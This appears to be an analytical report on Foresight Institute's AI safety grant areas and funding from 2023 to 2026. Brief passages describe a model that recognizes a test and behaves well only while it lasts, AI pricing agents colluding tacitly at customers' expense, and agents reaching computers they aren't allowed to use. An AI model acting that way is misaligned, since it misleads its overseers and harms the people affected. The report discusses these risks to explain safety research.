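| Brain-inspired AI | Researchers borrow general principles from the brain | Least safe, because it is messy and lacks human safeguards such as compassion |
| Whole brain emulation | Researchers copy one person's brain | Probably safest, because it has human values and psychologists could screen it |

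Emulation and brain-inspired AI draw on much of the same neuroscience, but brain-inspired AI needs less detail. If researchers discover how the brain learns so efficiently, they may be able to build better AI long before they can copy a mind. Eth therefore supported speeding up emulation only if this didn't make brain-inspired AI more likely to come first.

Eth's solution was to develop tiny probes that could measure activity inside a living brain at the scale of a synapse. Emulation would probably need them, whereas brain-inspired AI might not. Developing them would have suited Foresight, which has a long history in nanotechnology, but its launch announcements didn't single them out.

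The workshop report acknowledges the danger, and Thiergart argued for keeping some technical findings confidential. But in a later call for proposals, Foresight Institute asked for work that models AI architectures on biological systems, which is close to the route Eth ranked as least safe. It also asked for ways to use neuroscience to make AI more transparent, and a small grant is unlikely to produce AGI by itself. Still, it is hard to see how designing AI to resemble the brain fits a strategy of getting emulation first.

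#### What emulations would do

Bostrom objected that even if emulations came first, somebody could still build unaligned AGI afterwards, so humanity would face two dangerous transitions instead of one. Eth replied that emulations would make the second safer, because they might think a thousand times faster than people and society could choose to copy people who were unusually intelligent and ethical.

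But companies might choose differently. Eth drew on Robin Hanson, who predicts that markets would favor the most profitable workers. Even if emulations were careful and law-abiding, strong competition could push their employers to cut corners on safety. Jacob Cannell told the workshop that emulations would also have to cost no more than AGI to be economically viable. If they cost more, companies would have little reason to wait for them.

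Emulations might also be conscious, and running thousands of copies to solve humanity's alignment problem would then raise the question of what people owe them. Robert Long of the Center for AI Safety discussed their welfare at the workshop, and the report lists the mistreatment of conscious emulations as a concern.

Some neurotechnology projects avoid these problems because they don't require an emulation. The group that placed third at the workshop wanted to run many small brain-computer interface experiments, each costing less than $1 million, and then focus on whatever worked. For example, an interface might let people give an AI richer feedback about what they want. Nobody knew whether this would help with alignment, but researchers could find out in months, so it suited short timelines better.

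### Security and cryptography

Security grants have a more direct connection to AI safety. A company may spend months training a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief who copies the model can remove those safeguards and run it anywhere. Better security makes theft harder and can also stop an AI agent from reaching computers it isn't supposed to use. These benefits don't depend on a scientific breakthrough or on whether AGI is two years away or twenty.

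Protecting models from theft is in some tension with Foresight's preference for a multipolar world. If nobody can steal the best models, they stay with the few companies that built them. The book accepts this kind of lead as long as those who hold it can't use it for violence.

Foresight Institute also wanted cryptography to help competing AI developers coordinate. Suppose two companies agree not to release any model that testing shows can help users make biological weapons. Neither wants the other to inspect its model, because an inspector could learn valuable secrets.

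In one solution, each company publishes a fingerprint of its model, which is a short code calculated from the model that would change if the model did. The company then runs the test and produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the model with that fingerprint passed, but doesn't reveal how the model works. When the company later offers the model to customers, it can prove that the fingerprint is the same. This would close the gap in the book's simpler proposal for private testing.

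Such a proof covers only the models a company chooses to disclose, so it can't rule out a second, secret model in another data center. It also can't show that the test is any good, and a model might recognize the test and behave well only while it lasts. The companies would still need other ways to detect hidden training, and they would also have to want an agreement.

### Games and simulations with many AI systems

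The multi-agent area comes most directly from the book. Foresight used the book's vocabulary when it asked for "pareto-preferred and positive-sum dynamics" in the area's description. The hope is that researchers can put AI agents into simulated markets or negotiations, change the rules and see when the agents cooperate, deceive or conspire. Designers could then use the better rules in real systems.

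Foresight wanted agents to cooperate without colluding, but both can arise in the same way, when each side expects the other to respond in kind. If two shops let AI agents set their prices, either agent could win customers by charging less, but the other would match the cut the next day and both would lose money. The agents may learn to keep prices high without exchanging a message. Neighbors who return each other's tools cooperate for a similar reason, since each knows that the other will stop lending if a borrowed drill isn't returned.

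In this case, however, the shops' customers pay for the agents' cooperation. A simulation of only the two agents would show both better off, which looks like a Pareto-preferred result. Researchers have to include everyone the agents might harm, and those people can be hard to identify outside a simple game.

Foresight has kept the same broad aim since the launch. Its *Safe multi-agent scenarios* warns that groups of agents can behave in ways that are hard to predict, but also expects them to help people with collective problems. Foresight asked in a later call for proposals, *II. Coordination and accountability*, for ways to coordinate AI systems without giving all the power to one model, laboratory or government.

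The hardest step is applying the results of these experiments to much more capable AI. Weaker agents may not be capable of the collusion Yudkowsky described, so not finding it in an experiment would provide little reassurance about later systems. Developers would also have to adopt whatever safeguards come out of the research.

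## Was the work neglected? Grants, rival funders and changing priorities, 2023 to 2026

A problem is neglected if it receives little money and work relative to its importance. When Foresight called its three areas "under-explored and under-funded", it was claiming both that few others were paying for the work and that the work deserved more money. We can partly check the first claim by looking at other funders. The second depends on whether the research can succeed and whether success would make AI safer.

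### The first ten grants

In its Manifund appeal, Foresight Institute reported giving $440,000 to ten projects since August 2023, often granting only the minimum they had requested. It thought these projects could have made good use of $2.4 million in total, of which it had supplied about 18%. It also couldn't fund 12 other applications it judged worthy, which had requested between $890,000 and $3.1 million in total. Filling both gaps would have taken another $2.9 million to $5.1 million.

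Foresight must have written the appeal before November 2024, when it announced a fourth area and a larger budget. It asked for $1 million and said it could use up to $3 million. It planned to spend 20% of any donation on running the program, including evaluating the grants' impact.

These figures are weak evidence of neglect. Foresight decided which applications were worthy, and it reported the results in a request for money. Most funders also have good applicants they can't afford to fund. In 2026 grantmaking.ai, a new program that supports many kinds of AI safety projects, gave $1 million to 33 of the 91 projects its reviewers had endorsed, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. That is 36%, whereas Foresight had funded 45% of the applications it considered worthy. The two programs used different standards in different years, but the comparison doesn't suggest that Foresight's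 areas were unusually short of money.

The largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), instead had too few staff to make grants, according to Peter Favaloro, who makes technical AI safety grants there. He added that when it looked for opportunities it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start.

### Who else was paying in 2023

The multi-agent area already had a specialist funder, the Cooperative AI Foundation, which started in 2021 with a $15 million commitment and supports research on how AI systems can cooperate. In 2023 it gave Akbir Khan of University College London £10,000 to study "opponent shaping", in which an agent chooses its actions partly to influence what other agents learn. It also ran a contest that drew 672 submissions from 117 teams. Some of its later grants were much larger, including $150,974 to Eugene Vinitsky of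 New York University for work on agents that adapt to new teams. Foresight later funded Chandler Smith of the Cooperative AI Foundation.

OpenAI announced a $1 million security grant program in June 2023, two months before Foresight launched its own. OpenAI mainly wanted to use AI to defend computers, whereas Foresight also wanted to secure AI systems themselves. In October, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI companies, established a fund of more than $10 million for AI safety. The fund later invited cybersecurity proposals, and the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million for 11 projects on cybersecurity and other topics. Neither program focused on capability-based security, so Foresight has a stronger case that this area was neglected than that AI security as a whole was.

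Brain emulation was probably the most neglected of the three areas as an approach to AI safety. It was less neglected as neuroscience, because governments were already paying for much of the research it needs, including the mapping of fly and mouse brains. The other two areas also received attention outside AI safety, since companies spend heavily on computer security and economists have studied game theory for decades. Foresight's claim of neglect holds only if it is about applying these fields to advanced AI.

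General AI safety funders also had far more money than Foresight. Manifund's bulletin puts the Survival and Flourishing Fund's total for 2023 at $33 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made many smaller grants, gave about $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024. Either fund could have supported work in Foresight's areas, but these totals don't show how much money went to it.

Foresight may also have filled a gap in small grants, whatever their subject. *We're building grantmaking.ai* argues that established funders are best suited to large grants and people they already know, and that many small projects fall outside their reach. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell 2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this work. With so few grantmakers, funders have little time for a $44,000 proposal from a stranger.

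But in 2023 such applicants had other options. The Long-Term Future Fund was making 100 to 200 grants a year, typically of $10,000 to $150,000, and Manifund gave $1.57 million to 27 technical safety projects. The funding gap seems to have widened in 2025, when the Long-Term Future Fund's public database lists only 20 grants, worth $1.2 million. Foresight was planning to give several times as much that year, so it may have mattered more as a source of small grants in 2025 than when its grants began.

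### Neglected for a reason?

Other funders may have ignored these areas because they expected little from them. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, considered a brain emulation charity in *The Big Nonprofits Post*. He was willing to accept the risk of emulations if they could arrive in time to matter, but he had little confidence that they would work.

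He had doubts about cooperative AI too. Reviewing a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, he argued that sufficiently capable AI systems should be able to act as one without people working out the game theory for them. He also thought that even if the researchers found answers, people might not use them.

Mowshowitz said that he hadn't had time to investigate the science of emulation and wasn't confident in his view of the laboratory, so his doubts are limited evidence that the areas are unpromising. A busy generalist will tend to pass over an unfamiliar field whether or not it is promising. That leaves an opening for a funder with specialist knowledge, which Foresight claimed to have in security.

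Foresight answered the objection by offering grants for research into why an area might not matter. It also told donors that all three areas might have little effect on AI safety, even if the projects succeeded. This was unusually candid, but a researcher who hopes for another grant has little reason to conclude that the funder has chosen the wrong field. None of the past multi-agent projects Foresight describes was research of this kind, and the offer was no longer on the list of topics by November 2024.

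### What the grants produced

The grants are hard to trace to results. One went to Keenan Pepper for a project called "Embedded Agency Playgrounds". An embedded agent is part of the world it acts in and may be able to alter its own workings, unlike a chess program, which can't change the computer it runs on by moving a piece. Pepper expected very capable AI to become embedded eventually, because access to itself would help it with many tasks. This could be very dangerous if it first happened on the open internet, so he proposed to study it in simple mathematical environments. An early notice promised a preliminary report, but Foresight's own description of the project gives its aims and no findings.

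The other two areas are no easier to check. The grantees in Foresight Institute's latest call for proposals, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, include Gernot Heiser, who helped create the secure kernel seL4, and the neuroscientist Ed Boyden. The list of grantees gives names and institutions but no results. Heiser and Boyden had long careers before the program, so their published work isn't necessarily a result of it.

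The list also gives some reason to doubt that Foresight mainly reaches people whom others overlook, since it includes Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Adam Gleave of FAR AI and the training program MATS, all well known in the field. It also includes Mark Miller, who co-wrote the book on which much of the program is based. Foresight asks successful applicants about their connections to the institute, a sensible precaution for a funder that draws on its own network.

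There appears to be no independent evaluation of the program's results. The closest is a short entry by Mowshowitz (2025) in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*. He saw Foresight's main advantage as outreach beyond the standard AI safety network, but rated his confidence "Low". He had also advised Foresight on a few potential grants, so he was not fully independent.

### A larger budget and a fourth area

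Foresight Institute (2024) says it distributed about $1.5 million in AI safety grants in 2024. Siviq's summary of Foresight's tax return for that year lists only 11 grants, totaling $779,000. The summary may be incomplete, because US charities report grants to individuals and foreign organizations separately from grants to domestic organizations.

In November 2024, Foresight Institute said it would give $1.5 million to $2 million a year and added a fourth area, automated research and forecasting. Within a few months the planned budget had risen to between $4.5 million and $5.5 million, according to the institute's *Request for Proposals* (2025). The source of the extra money is unclear. Foresight's assets nearly tripled in 2024, to $8.9 million, according to Siviq's summary, which is consistent with a large donation.

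The new area is hard to call neglected. AI companies had strong commercial reasons to automate research, and OpenAI already planned to build an automated alignment researcher. Foresight had a narrower gap in mind. It wanted open-source research agents that people could adapt to different fields, and companies might have less reason to give those away. But an agent that can design experiments in any field can also help make AI more powerful, so this work doesn't clearly favor safety.

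In its 2025 call, Foresight also argued more explicitly that the work was neglected. It said that many funders concentrated on aligning AI systems, while it would support human capabilities, automated research and secure cooperation. It refused to fund general alignment research. Alignment was attracting money. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with more than £15 million, and the total later reached £27 million. However, that funding doesn't by itself show that other areas had too little.

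By May, Foresight had become more specific about what it wanted. Its *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025) strongly favored proposals that matched its published requests and set "a far higher standard" for anything else. This probably made applications easier to compare, but it also reduced the chances of applicants with unexpected ideas.

### Why Foresight turned to decentralization

Foresight replaced the program around the end of 2025. The old program took applications until at least September 30, according to *Request for Proposals, AI Safety Grant*. Foresight announced two "Nodes", shared workplaces that offer grants, office space and computing power, in *AI for Safety and Science Nodes in Berlin and the Bay Area*. Their first application round closed on December 31.

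At the 2023 launch, Foresight had emphasized short timelines and how neglected the work was. Now it said it wanted AI to speed up science without "locking in centralized power structures". The fear of concentrated power came from the book. In 2023 it had mainly been a reason to fund one of the three grant areas, but it had since become a reason for the whole program, including the offices and computers. Foresight hopes that other groups will set up their own Nodes and share computing power and talent, so that researchers depend less on a few large companies.

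The new program covers more subjects with less money. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* gives the budget as "around $3M" a year, which is between a third and almost half less than the old program's. The old program funded only AI safety, whereas the new one also funds longevity research and molecular nanotechnology, which don't have to meet the AI safety criteria. Foresight gives larger grants in the safety areas but doesn't publish the split, so we can only say that AI safety gets less than $3 million a year.

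Foresight reorganized the areas again for its next call, which closed on October 31, 2026.

| Area by the end of 2024 | First Nodes program | Call that closed in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurotechnology and brain emulation | AI for neurotechnology and emulation | Part of "AI-first science", with biology and nanotechnology |
| Security and cryptography | Split into "AI for Security" and "Private AI" | No separate area; "Local compute" continues some of the work on privacy |
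| Safe multi-agent scenarios | "Decentralized & Cooperative AI" | "Coordination and accountability", which adds AI insurance and open governance |
| Automated research and forecasting | "AI for Science & Epistemics" | No separate area; Foresight favors projects in every area that use AI to do the work |

Foresight's case for emulation changed the most. In 2023 emulation was supposed to help humanity survive AGI, and in the first Nodes program Foresight still valued it for improving "humanity's defensive position". In the latest call, Foresight presents it mainly as one of the projects that a good transition to advanced AI would make possible. Applicants still have to explain how their work reduces the risk from AI, so Foresight hasn't entirely given up the original argument.

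Foresight strongly prefers people who will work in person at its Nodes in San Francisco or Berlin. This doesn't fit the aim of decentralization, because San Francisco is already a center of the AI industry and the preference makes it harder to reach overlooked researchers elsewhere, although Foresight has also added a community Node in Cape Town with a local partner.

Foresight also began to require open-source work, which it had previously only preferred. Open publication lets people outside the large companies use the results, but some of them could use security tools to attack computers. In its first Nodes program, Foresight asked for AI that finds software flaws by itself, which a developer might not want to release to everyone.

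### The 2026 call and its rivals

Foresight Institute still justifies its funding by saying the work is neglected. In the September 2026 text of its call, it said that it was focusing on "things we think are largely neglected" and that it was "uniquely suited to funding", but it gave no figures for other funders' spending. At the time, its stated worry about the AI industry was centralization. By late November it had added the development of "civilization-destroying capabilities", which brought the call closer to mainstream concerns about AI safety.

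The claim of neglect is now hardest to defend for multi-agent work. Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* announced a joint fund with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA. The fund is more than three times the Nodes' annual budget. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that has supported the Cooperative AI Foundation, gave about $30 million in 2025 and planned to give up to $100 million in 2026. Its priorities include cooperation between advanced AI systems, and EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* also mentions the nonprofit's interest in information security.

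AI safety philanthropy as a whole has grown much faster than Foresight's program. The 13 funders in the main table of Manifund's bulletin expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, including $1 billion from Coefficient Giving. Many of the figures are estimates, and the total counts some money twice because funders give to one another. The roughly $5 million Foresight planned for 2025 equaled nearly 1% of that year's total in the table. The whole Nodes budget equals less than 0.2% of the 2026 total.

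Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Only part of that would go to AI safety, but it could quickly make claims that the work is neglected out of date. It could also help Foresight's unsuccessful applicants, who can now let Foresight share their proposals with Lightcone Commons, a newer program that expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round.

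Foresight has a stronger case that local compute, meaning computers that individuals or communities own and control, was neglected. Manifund's bulletin doesn't list it among the larger funders' priorities. But here too there may be a reason for the neglect. Grants in the call are typically $30,000 to $100,000, which buys very little computing power compared with what the leading AI companies have. A local cluster could let a small group work on private data without sending it to a large company, but it is much less clear that many such clusters would stop the leading companies from gaining more power.
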